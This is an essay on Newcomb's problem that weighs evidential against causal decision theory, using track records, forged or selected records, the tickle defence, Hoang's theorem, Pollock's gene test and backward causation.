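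If an agent starts with a uniform prior over the Predictor's error rate and sees n correct predictions in a row, her expected error rate is 1/(n + 2). After 67 straight correct predictions about one-boxers, she should assign a probability of 1/69, or about 1.4%, to the Predictor being wrong about the next one. If the 67 predictions include both one-boxers and two-boxers, she has fewer observations for estimating each group's error rate and should expect more errors.

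This hardly matters at Newcomb's stakes, because any reliability above 0.5005 is enough. It does matter in cases that depend on extreme reliability, such as the Bomb case. There the agent can see a bomb in one of the boxes, and the Predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion, or 10⁻²⁴. To bring her expected error that low from a track record alone, she would need about 10²⁴ correct predictions. If all eight billion people on Earth played once a second and the Predictor never erred, that would take around four million years.

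She could get there faster if she suspected from the start that the Predictor might be perfect. Suppose she gives that a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% uniformly over error rates. Each hit then raises the probability that the Predictor is perfect, and her expected error falls roughly as 99/n², where n is the number of straight hits. She would still need about ten trillion of them. She also could not have got the 1% from the record, because it is an opinion about what sort of thing the Predictor is.

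Knowing how a predictor works can justify more confidence than its track record alone. A thousand heads in a row may leave someone unsure about a coin's next toss, but finding heads on both sides would settle it. In Neal's example, the player is a program running on an ordinary digital computer in a wholly artificial environment, so the Predictor could copy it and run the copy first. An agent who knew this could base her estimate of the error rate on how often computers fail. For human players, Neal argues that even an accuracy of 0.9999 would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts, because a stray memory or a broken pencil lead might change someone's mind. No finite track record could establish that a predictor is *certainly* correct, as the Predictor in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* is.

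A record also doesn't show why the forecasts and choices agree. Levi devised a game in 1982, quoted by Johnson, with two urns of opaque boxes. A million dollars is in 10 of the 100 boxes in the first urn and 90 of the 100 in the second. The player chooses either a box drawn from the first urn plus a transparent box holding $1,000, or only a box drawn from the second urn. Over many rounds, about 90% of those who take one box and about 10% of those who take two will find a million. A Predictor with 90% accuracy would produce the same statistics. In the urn game, however, the player's choice determines which urn her opaque box comes from, so even a causal decision theorist would give up the $1,000. She needs evidence beyond earlier players' winnings to know which game she is playing.

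The philosopher Andrew Irvine, whom Johnson also quotes, hoped to dissolve the paradox by giving up the assumption that past frequency is "an infallible guide to probability". That assumption is false, but the argument for one-boxing doesn't need it. The sceptic above treats the record as fallible evidence, thinks it is probably luck, and takes one box anyway. A causal decision theorist could agree with all her probabilities and still take both boxes.

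### Selected and forged records

So far, the agent has seen a complete and accurate record. Suppose instead that a promoter has 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses. On average, one will get all ten right, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The promoter introduces that person to the agent as a Predictor and doesn't mention the others.

Ten correct predictions in a row would normally multiply the odds of skill by about 926, since a skilled Predictor has a 90% chance of such a run and a guesser has one chance in 1,024. But the agent has learned only that the promoter found somebody with a perfect record. With 1,024 guessers to choose from, the promoter had a 63% chance of finding one by luck alone. If the alternative is a single skilled Predictor, the evidence multiplies the odds of skill by only about 1.4. An agent who started at one in a million would remain far below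 the threshold. Ten new correct forecasts could take her past it, provided that the promoter could not replace the Predictor after a miss.

Forgery is worse, because more of the same evidence doesn't help. A forger can produce any number of apparently correct predictions, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. A long, spotless record soon rules out guessing, but it barely changes the odds between skill and forgery, and shifts them slightly towards forgery because a Predictor with 99% accuracy would eventually make a mistake. If the contents of a forger's box have nothing to do with the agent's choice, the earlier threshold still applies. An evidential decision theorist will then take both boxes, however long the record, if she thinks forgers are more than about 980 times as common as skilled Predictors. If M is ten times K, a ratio of about nine to one is enough. Forgers could easily outnumber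 skilled Predictors by nine to one, and 980 to one is also believable, since nobody has yet encountered a skilled Predictor.

Neal's own plan for a workable Predictor starts with a faked track record. The Predictor will base its forecasts on what it knows about different categories of people, so it must first learn how each category chooses. It can't learn this by asking them, because the question would be hypothetical. Instead, a "resourceful and unscrupulous" Predictor recruits people, tells them it has some accuracy R, and bribes others to pose as former players and testify that its forecasts were correct. From the recruits' choices, it works out whether it could achieve R with people who behave that way. If not, it claims a lower accuracy to new recruits, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Neal concedes that there might be no such accuracy above 0.5005, but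 thinks this unlikely.

The first real players may need some faked evidence too. After that, the Predictor can cite its real successes, and later players will have a true belief about its accuracy, supported by true evidence. Neal is partly answering José Luis Bermúdez, who challenged defenders of Newcomb's problem to explain how a rational agent could come to have the probabilities the problem requires.

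The plan explains how the evidence could become genuine, but a player who knew about the plan would have trouble telling whether it had yet, because the recruits heard much the same testimony. Neal suggests that the Predictor might offer guarantees of authenticity. An evidential decision theorist could need surprisingly little reassurance. If R is 0.7, a full box is 40 percentage points more likely for real players who take one box than for those who take both. Suppose that for deceived recruits the choice makes no difference to that probability. Then she should take one box as long as her chance of being a real player is more than 1 in 400.

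### An experiment with an invented record

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) showed 40 people an invented track record. The participants had just answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemma games, in which each of two players does better by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. Shafir and Tversky then told them, falsely, that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in one last problem. Box A held 20 points and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. Participants read that, so far, 92% of people who chose only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of people who chose both boxes.

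Here r1 is 0.92 and r2 is 0.83, which are the figures Levi would have wanted. Their sum is 1.75, well over the threshold of 1.08 for these prizes. On an evidential calculation, Box B alone was worth 230 points and both boxes were worth 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 65% took only Box B and 35% took both.

Shafir and Tversky regard the majority's choice as a mistake. They argue that if the Predictor is only a good judge of character, people do better with both boxes, and they attribute one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome that they know is already settled. An evidential decision theorist would say that the other 35% had made the mistake. The experiment doesn't settle which group was mistaken, but it does show that many people will act on a stated record without any account of how the Predictor works. This may not hold for larger prizes,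 since Neal estimates that the stakes were around a dollar and suggests that participants may not have thought scepticism worth the effort. Everyone also saw the same percentages, so we can't tell how many would have switched if the program had been less accurate, for instance at the 0.6 that Nozick thought too low for anybody to take one box.

Shafir and Tversky don't report how they filled Box B. Neal guesses that they always put in 250 points, to avoid controversy. If so, the experiment's "Predictor" predicted that every participant would take only Box B, and the participants who took both boxes got 270 points each while the others got 250.

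Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have predicted people's choices from their earlier answers, with an accuracy of 70% for one-boxers and 71% for two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people on whom they measured its accuracy. A rule no better than a coin toss has about one chance in 120 of getting at least 28 out of 40 people right, but someone who tried a hundred unrelated rules of that kind would have a better than even chance of finding one that did. Several dozen earlier answers provide plenty of rules to try. Neal still finds it plausible that a rule of this sort could predict choices significantly better than chance. Testing that would mean choosing the rule first and then trying it on new people.

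## Does the record apply to you?

A Predictor that correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers may still be very poor at predicting a particular player. She knows things about herself that no record of other people covers, such as what she has read, which way she is leaning and whether she has a headache. An evidential decision theorist can't ignore these facts, because she uses probabilities conditional on everything she knows as well as on the act.

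Neal therefore adds a requirement. Let C be the event that the prediction is correct, and let B be everything the player knows while she deliberates. She faces a genuine Newcomb problem only if

P(C | one box and B) = P(C | both boxes and B) = R.

Given the player's choice, the other things she knows, B, must not move the probability of a correct prediction away from the predictor's reliability, R. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal cites, similarly requires that nobody facing the problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from the others facing it. A good track record can support a value of R for the population, but it can't show whether a particular player's B changes the probability for her.

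### The philosophy student

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019) describe a game show in which an oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews two contestants. The first, a working single parent, takes one box and wins the million while the second contestant's classmates scoff. The second, a graduate student in philosophy, mentions that Cassandra asked her about nothing else. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000.

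The student chose well in taking both boxes, although Hoefer and colleagues favour one-boxing and Neal suspects them of making fun of two-boxers. She had just heard what philosophy students think of one-boxing, and she knew that Cassandra had no other basis for a prediction, so she could work out before choosing that the box was empty. If she had left the $1,000, she would have got nothing. An evidential decision theorist in her place would also have taken both boxes.

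Neal then changes the story so that the student has only just begun her degree, after a career in military intelligence, and hasn't heard what her classmates think. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of how philosophy students choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. It is weaker evidence if she thinks her old job makes her unusual, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers.

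Hoefer and colleagues expect a prediction to fit the person because a rational player's choice has to cohere with the rest of her psychology over time, and so shares a cause with the prediction. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different view after the Predictor has finished examining them. They can, but the record already includes other people's changes of mind. The possibility of reconsidering undermines R for this player only if she thinks she is more prone to it than they were, or might do it in a way that the Predictor would miss.

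### Sorting players into groups

To find out when the requirement holds, Neal works through a Predictor that knows only which group each player belongs to. In the two groups from the previous section, 5% of the large group and 55% of the small group one-box. If the large group makes up 80% of the population, the Predictor has to randomise to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The highest accuracy it can reach for both is 77%, by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group.

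Suppose the player knows her group and the Predictor's rule for it. In the large group, her box is full with probability 0.139 whatever she does, so one-boxing has an expected value of $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000. In the small group, the box is certainly full, and the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. In either group, her choice is no evidence of whether the box is full, so evidential and causal decision theorists would both take both boxes.

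Now suppose she knows all the percentages but not her own group. This is hardly possible if the Predictor sorts people by age or height, but it's quite possible if it sorts them by brain volume or a gene variant. Of all one-boxers, 73% come from the small group, compared with only 11% of two-boxers. If she takes one box, then, she has probably learned that she belongs to the small group, where every box is full. The probability that hers is full comes to

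0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.77.

If she takes both boxes, the same sum gives 0.23. These are exactly the population's figures. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing is worth about $770,000 and two-boxing about $231,000. Neal proves that this holds for any number of groups and any percentages, so it must also hold for a player who has no idea what the percentages are. The proof assumes that, within a group, the forecast and the choice are independent, and that the player has no other clue to her group.

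A more ordinary player would know her group but not how its members choose. She then has to learn about them from the only member she can observe, which is herself. If she takes one box, she should raise her estimate of how many people in her group do. Neal models a player who starts with a uniform prior over the share of one-boxers in each of two groups, discards every combination that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible, and then updates on her own choice. Her probability that the Predictor got her right depends on the sizes of the groups:

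| Division of players between the groups | Player in the larger group | Player in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 60/40 | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 80/20 | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 95/5 | 0.704 | 0.620 |

With this prior, the figures are the same whether she takes one box or both. When the groups are equal in size, nothing distinguishes them, so knowing which one she is in doesn't help her. When they are unequal, the figure for her group differs from 0.7, but the average over all players is still 0.7 (0.6 × 0.727 + 0.4 × 0.660 is 0.70). For a player who doesn't know the sizes and has no reason to think that one group is larger, the figure is also 0.7.

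With other priors, the record can be an even worse guide for the player. In Neal's most extreme case, she belongs to a group that makes up 20% of the population. Before hearing about the Predictor, she expected about 40% of her own group and 28% of the other group to take one box. She should then think the Predictor is right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both.

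Neal correctly counts this as a failure of the requirement, but an evidential decision theorist would still take one box, because she would value it at $769,000 and both boxes at $714,000. She prefers one box whenever the two probabilities add up to more than 1 + K/M, or 1.001, and here they add up to 1.056. The sum is higher still in every other case that Neal tabulates for R = 0.7. Neal's requirement is therefore stricter than necessary for making evidential and causal decision theorists disagree.

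### What only the player knows

A player also belongs to groups that the Predictor may not know about, such as people who have read Nozick's paper or people who developed a headache while deliberating. Neal adds a private trait of this kind to the model. If half of the population has the trait, and the Predictor's two groups are equal, the player's probability stays at 0.700. If she knows that only a fifth of people share her trait, it falls to 0.562, which is still well above the evidential threshold of 0.5005.

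Real players know many such facts, and some bear directly on the choice. A player might think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems clever and unusual to her, and doubt that a Predictor using only group statistics could have anticipated it. Neal suggests that the Predictor could keep its groups secret, or make them so narrow that traits rare in the population are common within a group. Neither precaution would convince a player who thinks she is unique that the statistics apply to her, although most people who think of a clever argument for taking both boxes are not unique.

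A decision to randomise is a more serious problem than a headache. The Predictor described earlier is right 80% of the time because it can tell players who one-box with probability 0.8 from players who do so with probability 0.2. A player who has just settled on 0.8 can deduce that it predicted one-boxing for her. The prediction is then certain to be right if her die selects one box and certain to be wrong if it selects both, so her two probabilities of a correct prediction are 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.8. They add up to 1, which is too low to favour one-boxing, so an evidential decision theorist has no reason left to leave the $1,000 when her die selects one box.

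Before the die lands, she still thinks that the Predictor has an 80% chance of being right. Neal therefore considers a weaker requirement, under which only this overall probability has to equal R. This allows players to randomise, but it removes the evidence that made one-boxing attractive. Neal also mentions a variant by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the Predictor foresees the player's probability of one-boxing and fills the box with that probability. An evidential decision theorist would then choose a probability of 1 and a causal decision theorist 0, so the two theories disagree again, but the Predictor may be right only half the time. A player can also randomise without a die. She could decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number, provided she hasn't added them up before.

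### The tickle defence

A randomiser knows her inclination exactly, because she chose it. Some defenders of EDT hold that any clear-headed player knows her own inclinations well enough that she learns nothing more from her act. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and it grew out of medical examples like Nozick's hereditary disease.

In *Decision*, Jeffrey uses the hypothesis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s, that a gene inclines people to smoke and separately gives them cancer. Suppose that smoking itself does no harm, and that 90% of smokers with the bad variant will continue to smoke and 20% will get cancer, compared with 50% and 1% of those with the good variant. A smoker who gives herself a 30% chance of having the bad variant should put her risk of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. Quitting would be good news, although it would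 not protect her. If she learned which variant she had, her risk would be 20% or 1% whatever she did, and even an evidential decision theorist would tell her to keep smoking if she enjoyed it.

According to the tickle defence, she doesn't need a laboratory. The gene must work through something, such as a craving (the "tickle"). Once she notices the craving, she already has evidence that she carries the gene, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it, so the craving "screens off" the act from the gene.

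*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) recounts how the philosopher Ellery Eells extended this to all rational agents. Something in the player's mind must have enabled the Predictor to forecast her choice. If she is rational, Eells argued, it can influence that choice only by giving her certain beliefs and desires. She can learn what these are by introspection, and this knowledge, which Eells called a metatickle, screens off her act from the contents of the box. An evidential decision theorist who knows her own mind will therefore take both boxes. If Eells is right, the record stops applying to the player once she has examined herself carefully enough.

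Ahmed's answer, which Neal quotes, concerns two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma who think alike, but it also applies to Newcomb's problem. If they share only an inclination, and each can feel it, Ahmed agrees that the act provides no further evidence. But they might share a "chancy mechanism of deliberation". Then a player can know all her beliefs, desires and inclinations throughout the process without knowing how it will end. She can find that out only by deciding, so her decision still gives her new evidence. A Predictor that had captured the whole process, not just its starting point, would know something she could not learn in advance by introspection.

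So the tickle defence works against some Predictors but not others. Ahmed guesses that the participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment took the invented MIT program to be detecting their initial inclinations. If they did, then by EDT they should have taken both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think the participants believed this about the program.

Another way round the defence is a common cause that affects which decision theory people follow. Neal imagines a lesion that causes cancer and also makes people reason like causal decision theorists. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the statistics, but those with the lesion conclude that they may as well smoke, while the others abstain. Nobody has a craving that would reveal beforehand whether she has the lesion. Eells ruled this out, arguing that a rational person's choice of decision rule does not depend on such causes. Neal replies that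 people need only be *trying* to be rational. After decades of debate over Newcomb's problem, one side or the other must have been mistaken despite careful thought. Ahmed also dismisses the story, because a realistic lesion would make people smoke whether or not they had heard of the statistics. Neal finds this odd, because Ahmed appeals to a shared process of deliberation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

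### Deliberation as learning

Eells and Jeffrey did not say in detail how a player gets from her first thoughts to complete self-knowledge, but Jeffrey's urn model illustrates how this might happen. The player's choice and the Predictor's forecast are separate draws from the same urn, which holds tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. At the start, every proportion is equally likely, so the chance that the Predictor drew a "2" is two in three if she draws a "2" and one in three if she draws a "1". As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that nearly all the tickets are of one kind, and her own draw gives her less and less evidence about the Predictor's. Two-boxing becomes the better choice by evidential standards when the difference between the two chances falls below K/M, or one in a thousand. Jeffrey sets the pace so that this takes about a minute.

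On Jeffrey's view, she was finding out how her mind was already made up, and he did not conclude that she had made a good decision. Newcomb's problem, on this view, is not a real decision problem, just as Escher's endless staircase is not a real staircase.

Brian Skyrms found a difficulty, set out by Huttegger, with the idea that deliberation leads to two-boxing. Suppose the player grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better, and that her choice becomes weaker evidence about the box as she approaches certainty either way. While she is undecided, the evidence is strong and one-boxing looks better, so she grows more confident that she will take one box. As her confidence grows, the evidence weakens, until the two acts look equally good. She stops there, almost certain that she will take one box.

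Some invented numbers show how close she gets. Let x be her probability of one-boxing, and suppose that the probability of the box being full is higher by 3.2 × x × (1 − x) given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The difference is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided and shrinks to about 0.001 when she is 99.97% sure of one-boxing. She would end up taking both boxes only if she started out at least 99.97% sure of taking both.

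Eells replied that a player who needs to act will not stay undecided for long. Huttegger thinks this reply is beside the point, since a preference for quick decisions is not part of EDT, and proposes a different solution. In Skyrms's model, the player stops thinking as soon as the acts look equally good. But her choice is still correlated with the contents of the box at that point, so she has more to learn about herself. If she keeps thinking, the correlation weakens further, two-boxing comes to look better, and she becomes certain that she will take both boxes. In Huttegger's model, this happens from any starting point.

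The result assumes that further thought keeps weakening the correlation, which Huttegger acknowledges might not happen. Deliberation can go round in circles, and the Predictor may know more about how the player makes decisions than she can find out by thinking. Such a player does not act "with integrity", in Huttegger's terms, because she believes that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses is influencing her choice. An evidential decision theorist may still advise her to take one box.

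David Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who lack full self-knowledge. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare the best versions of two theories, and that causal decision theorists also idealise when they assume that an agent can weigh every relevant causal relationship. That is a fair reply, but Newcomb's player has been told that someone predicts people like her rather well, and she could reasonably take this as evidence that she does not know herself completely.

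### What does the Predictor know that she doesn't?

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a theorem about how much self-ignorance one-boxing requires. The player uses the evidential calculation and believes that the Predictor shares her prior and has all her information and more. The Predictor calculates a probability f that she will take one box, then fills the opaque box with probability f. She doesn't know f, but has her own probability p that she will one-box. If she learned f she would adopt it, since the Predictor is better informed, so her expectation of f must be p.

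Let σ² be the variance of f as she sees it, which measures how far she expects the extra information to move the forecast away from p. The probability that she takes one box and finds it full is the expected value of f², which equals p² + σ². Dividing by p gives

P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p,

and a similar calculation gives

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p).

The difference between them is σ² / (p(1 − p)). She prefers one box if and only if this is at least K/M.

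The variance of her choice is p(1 − p), so the ratio is the share of her uncertainty about that choice that she expects the Predictor's extra information to remove. If she thinks the Predictor has no extra information, σ² is zero and she takes both boxes. If she thinks it knows so much that f will be very close to 0 or 1, the ratio is close to 1, and she takes one box whenever M is comfortably larger than K.

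At Newcomb's stakes, a slight advantage for the Predictor is enough to favor one-boxing. Suppose she is evenly undecided and thinks the Predictor's forecast is equally likely to be 48% or 52%. Then σ² is 0.0004, the ratio is 0.0016, and she takes one box. For her to take both, introspection would have to leave less than a thousandth of her uncertainty for the Predictor to resolve. Huttegger's players can achieve this because they may deliberate for as long as they like, but it would be hard for anyone else. If M were only ten times K, the Predictor's extra information would have to remove a tenth of her uncertainty to favor one-boxing, so introspection would be more likely to lead her to take both boxes.

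The theorem also explains how a player can accept a Predictor's record and still think it does not apply to her. One of Hoang's examples of a capable predictor is a philosopher who has posed the problem to generations of students. A new student might agree that the philosopher predicts students well but believe that she already knows everything about herself that the philosopher has noticed, so for her σ² is zero.

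Hoang's assumption that the Predictor has all of the player's information is strong. The group-sorting Predictor in Neal's model does not know about the headache or the clever argument. Hoang still expects one-boxing to look better the more the Predictor knows, but leaves open the case where the Predictor and the player each know things that the other doesn't.

### Pollock's gene test

If the player's ignorance about herself is what makes one-boxing attractive, it matters what she should do if she could remove that ignorance. John Pollock bases an argument for two-boxing on this question in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2010). He holds that considering how the Predictor makes its predictions leads to a more complete argument. Barring magic, the Predictor must have found some property that correlates with how people choose. Suppose this property is a gene with a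 "one-box" variant and a "two-box" variant, and that there is a test for it, which is free in one version of the problem and costs $500 in another.

Whichever variant the test finds, the player will know what is in the box, and she will take both boxes. Pollock regards this as uncontroversial. But if she would take both after either result, she should take both without the test and save the $500.

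Pollock adds that if the variants are equally common, rational players who take both boxes will receive $501,000 on average. Neal, who also recommends taking both, objects that a player who expects half a million dollars from doing so does not believe that her choice is a sign of an empty box, so she is not facing Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed replies, as Neal quotes him, that the player faces a different problem before the test than after it, because her act is a symptom of what is in the box only beforehand. One-boxing before the test and two-boxing after it would be inconsistent only if evidence without causal influence were irrelevant to choice, and to assume that "would be to beg the question against EDT". Ahmed is right about the logic, because an evidential decision theorist rejects the step from "both boxes whatever I learn" to "both boxes now" whenever her act is evidence about what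 she would learn.

Neal responds by going back to the lesion that affects people's decision rules, in a case where a smoker can pay a small sum to find out whether she has it. A causal decision theorist would call this a waste of money, since she will smoke either way. It seems that an evidential decision theorist should pay for the result and then smoke whatever it is, which Neal finds clearly irrational. Neal thinks the same of paying for Pollock's test, provided the offer is a rare piece of luck that comes after the prediction. If many players could take the test, the Predictor's data would no longer indicate how they choose.

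One-boxers have not found this persuasive, and Neal tries to explain why. Single-gene stories, Neal says, are too simple to believe. In a more realistic one, the players come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, ancestry and reading, and the Predictor draws on church membership lists, library records or perhaps bowling scores. It is right 80% of the time, and the player can't tell which of countless common influences connects her choice with its forecast. Neal believes that if she knew the connection, she would realize that she should take both boxes, and that only the difficulty of picturing so many possibilities keeps her from seeing this. An evidential decision theorist can accept this story and still repeat Ahmed's point that a player who knew the connection, and where she stood in it, would be facing a different problem.

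Whether an evidential decision theorist would pay for the test depends on how sure she is of what she will do. Suppose that R = 0.8 and that taking the test is not itself evidence about her genes. Without the test, she one-boxes and expects $800,000. If she is evenly undecided beforehand, her box is full with probability 0.5, so paying for the test and then taking both boxes is worth $500,500. She would turn down the test even if it were free, and if someone were about to tell her the result anyway, she would pay up to $299,000 to stop them. If she is certain that she will one-box, her box is full with probability 0.8, and paying for the test and then taking both boxes is worth $800,500. She would then pay $500 for the test even though she would take both boxes whatever the result, because once she knows the result, taking the extra $1,000 is no longer bad news. In both cases, a causal decision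 theorist would pay nothing to hear the result or to avoid it.

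## Does it matter how the predictor succeeds?

An evidential decision theorist who knows how likely the Predictor is to be right about her doesn't need to know how it succeeds. A causal decision theorist also needs to know whether her choice affects what is in the box. She should take both boxes if the Predictor reads her character and fills the box in advance, but only one if an accomplice waits to see what she takes before filling it.

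The predictor's record affects which explanations of its success are plausible, and an accomplice explains some records better than a good judge of character does. Most philosophers nevertheless assume that there is no accomplice. Ellery Eells, quoted in Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), held that on any plausible account some earlier state of the player must cause both the forecast and the choice, and he could think of no other causal explanation for successful prediction.

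If the accomplice never slips, the threshold is the one derived earlier: a causal decision theorist takes one box when her probability for the trick exceeds K/M. The condition can also cover less reliable tricks. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be her probabilities for the different ways in which the Predictor might succeed. For each of them, let dᵢ be the amount by which taking one box, instead of both, would raise the chance of a full box by influencing it. This is 0 for an honest forecaster, 1 for a perfect accomplice, and 0.5 for one who sees the choice only half the time and otherwise guesses. Averaged over all the possibilities, one-boxing gains her (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …) × M and costs her K, so she takes one box when

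c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … > K/M.

The evidential threshold has the same form, but it uses the whole difference between the chances of a full box given each choice, while the causal decision theorist counts only the part her choice would cause. At the usual stakes, she needs to be more than 99.9% sure that there is no perfect accomplice before she can take both boxes. That confidence is hard to justify, because many stage mind-readers use tricks.

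### Why a perfect record looks suspicious

Suppose, as an illustration, that she starts out very trusting. She gives an accomplice one chance in a million, and otherwise believes that the Predictor is an honest forecaster with an accuracy of 90%. She then sees 100 correct forecasts in a row. An accomplice would certainly produce that record, while the honest forecaster would produce it with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000266. Her probability of trickery is now

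0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0000266) ≈ 0.036.

This makes one-boxing worth about $35,000 more to her than two-boxing. She crossed the threshold at the 66th hit. If M were ten times K, she would have needed 111 hits to cross it.

Her suspicion of trickery grows because the honest forecaster she had in mind is not accurate enough to explain what she saw. It grows less if she also considers a more accurate honest forecaster. In the table below, her prior for trickery is still one in a million, but she moves some of the remaining probability from the 90% forecaster to an honest forecaster who is never wrong.

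| Prior for an honest, infallible forecaster | Probability of trickery after 100 hits | Causal advantage of one-boxing after 100 hits | Probability of trickery after 1,000 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | $35,300 | almost 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.035 | $34,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0078 | $6,800 | 0.0099 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | −$900 | 0.0001 |

As the run of hits gets longer, the probability of the 90% forecaster approaches zero and the probability of trickery approaches t/(t + h), where t and h are the priors for trickery and for honest infallibility. She can therefore come to favour taking one box after an unbroken run only if she initially thought trickery at least 1/999 as likely as honest infallibility. Most people would think trickery far more likely than that, since they have seen conjurors and have never met an infallible forecaster. If the honest forecaster is only nearly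 perfect, she will always favour one box after a long enough run. If that forecaster has an accuracy of 99.9% and a prior of one in 100, this takes about 2,300 hits.

A single miss matters much more to her than to an evidential decision theorist. If one of the 100 forecasts had been wrong, she would have ruled out an accomplice who never makes mistakes and gone back to taking both boxes. The miss would not have ruled out an accomplice who makes one mistake in a hundred, but in the first version of the example the probability of trickery would then be only about 0.0013, just high enough for her to take one box.

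She could learn more from players who tossed a coin to decide after the Predictor had supposedly filled the boxes. Someone who reads character cannot foresee the toss and will be right about half of these players, while an accomplice will be right about all of them. Ten correct predictions in a row about coin-tossers would be enough for one-boxing, as they were when the alternative was a guesser. They would be enough even for someone who had believed the Predictor infallible about everybody else. She could not use this test under Nozick's rule, which leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises.

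### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

Phyllis McKay suggested in *Analysis* in 2004 that an agent could reasonably come to suspect a trick. According to Slezak, McKay thought the Predictor's reliability was so extraordinary that it would undermine the belief that one's choice has no influence and make one suspect "some very cleverly arranged cheating". The cheating would have to be with the box. A forged record of the Predictor's success would give a causal decision theorist no reason to leave the $1,000, because her choice would still have no effect on what is in the box. McKay also considered whether the choice might influence the past but, as Neal notes, set that aside because it "brings in a whole host of new problems".

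Slezak replies that McKay is not free to change the story, in which the link between choice and prediction is meant to be inexplicable. Following Jeffrey, Slezak compares the problem to Escher's staircase, which nobody should try to build. Neal wants a version that could actually exist, and he excludes trickery by stipulating that the Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, that nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the Predictor has filled them, and that the players have strong enough evidence for all this that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken.

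This reply is correct for the textbook problem. An agent who is certain that her choice has no influence assigns a prior of zero to every trick that would give it influence, and no record can raise a probability of zero. But the reply doesn't help someone whose only evidence is the predictor's record. Slezak partly concedes this when he remarks that if the case were real, we would be desperate to find some plausible basis for it.

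Neal's condition about ignoring mistakes is also harder to meet than it looks. People can sensibly ignore one chance in 500 in most decisions, but here it is enough to make one-boxing worth $1,000 more than two-boxing to a causal decision theorist. Neal's own Predictor meets the condition fairly easily because it is right only 70% of the time, and its many wrong predictions are evidence that nobody is peeking. A causal decision theorist has the most reason to suspect a trick when the Predictor is nearly infallible, as Nozick wanted it to be.

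The same difficulty affects a remark by David Lewis, quoted in Price (2011), *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. Lewis would take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be", because taking it would not affect whether he got his million. That is a good reason if he knows it to be true, but if he has to infer it, the reliability of the process is part of his evidence, and high enough reliability is evidence against it.

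### Influencing the past

If an accomplice fills the box after the choice, everyone agrees that the choice influences what is in it. Backward causation, in which an effect comes before its cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Backward Causation*, 2001), is more contentious. People may agree on every physical detail of a case and still disagree about whether it involves backward causation.

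Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, imagines such a case. On his birthday, a philosopher finds two open boxes on his kitchen table. One holds a cheque for £1,000 and the other looks empty. A note explains that the second box contains a cheque too small to see, made out for £1,000,000 or for nothing, depending on a forecast of what he will do in the next minute. He assumes his younger sister is playing a joke, takes the £1,000, and gets nothing for the other box at the bank. But his sister denies it, and over the following months thousands of people report the same game, always with a correct forecast. Physicists receive letters signed "the dwarfs", which lead them to a series of discoveries.

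By his next birthday, the philosopher believes the dwarfs' explanation that they are far smaller than the particles in his body and track those particles accurately enough to calculate his behaviour up to 24 hours ahead. This time he leaves the £1,000 and collects a million. The year of scientific discoveries makes it reasonable to believe that the dwarfs are honest, infallible forecasters, whereas their record alone might have left him suspecting an elaborate hoax.

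That belief would normally lead a causal decision theorist to take both cheques, since on the dwarfs' account the positions and motions of particles the day before caused both the forecast and the choice. Schmidt accepts this as a "mechanically oriented" description but argues that people in such a world would prefer to describe leaving the £1,000 as a means of getting the dwarfs to have written the larger cheque. They would also hold players responsible for the forecast. In another version, tiny robots kill a dwarf whenever they predict that a player will take the £1,000, and Schmidt expects a court to convict a player who knowingly takes it. This influence on the past cannot create a paradox, because the dwarfs need more than 24 hours to affect anything a human could notice. By the time they could tell the player their forecast, he would already have chosen.

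Neal objects that the story has no backward causation in the ordinary sense. A two-boxer could also accept the court's verdict without agreeing that the player caused the death. Schmidt admits that whether there is backward causation depends on the judge's interests and purposes. On that view, one-boxers can use the story to describe their choice in causal terms, but it gives a two-boxer who uses "cause" mechanically no reason to change her mind.

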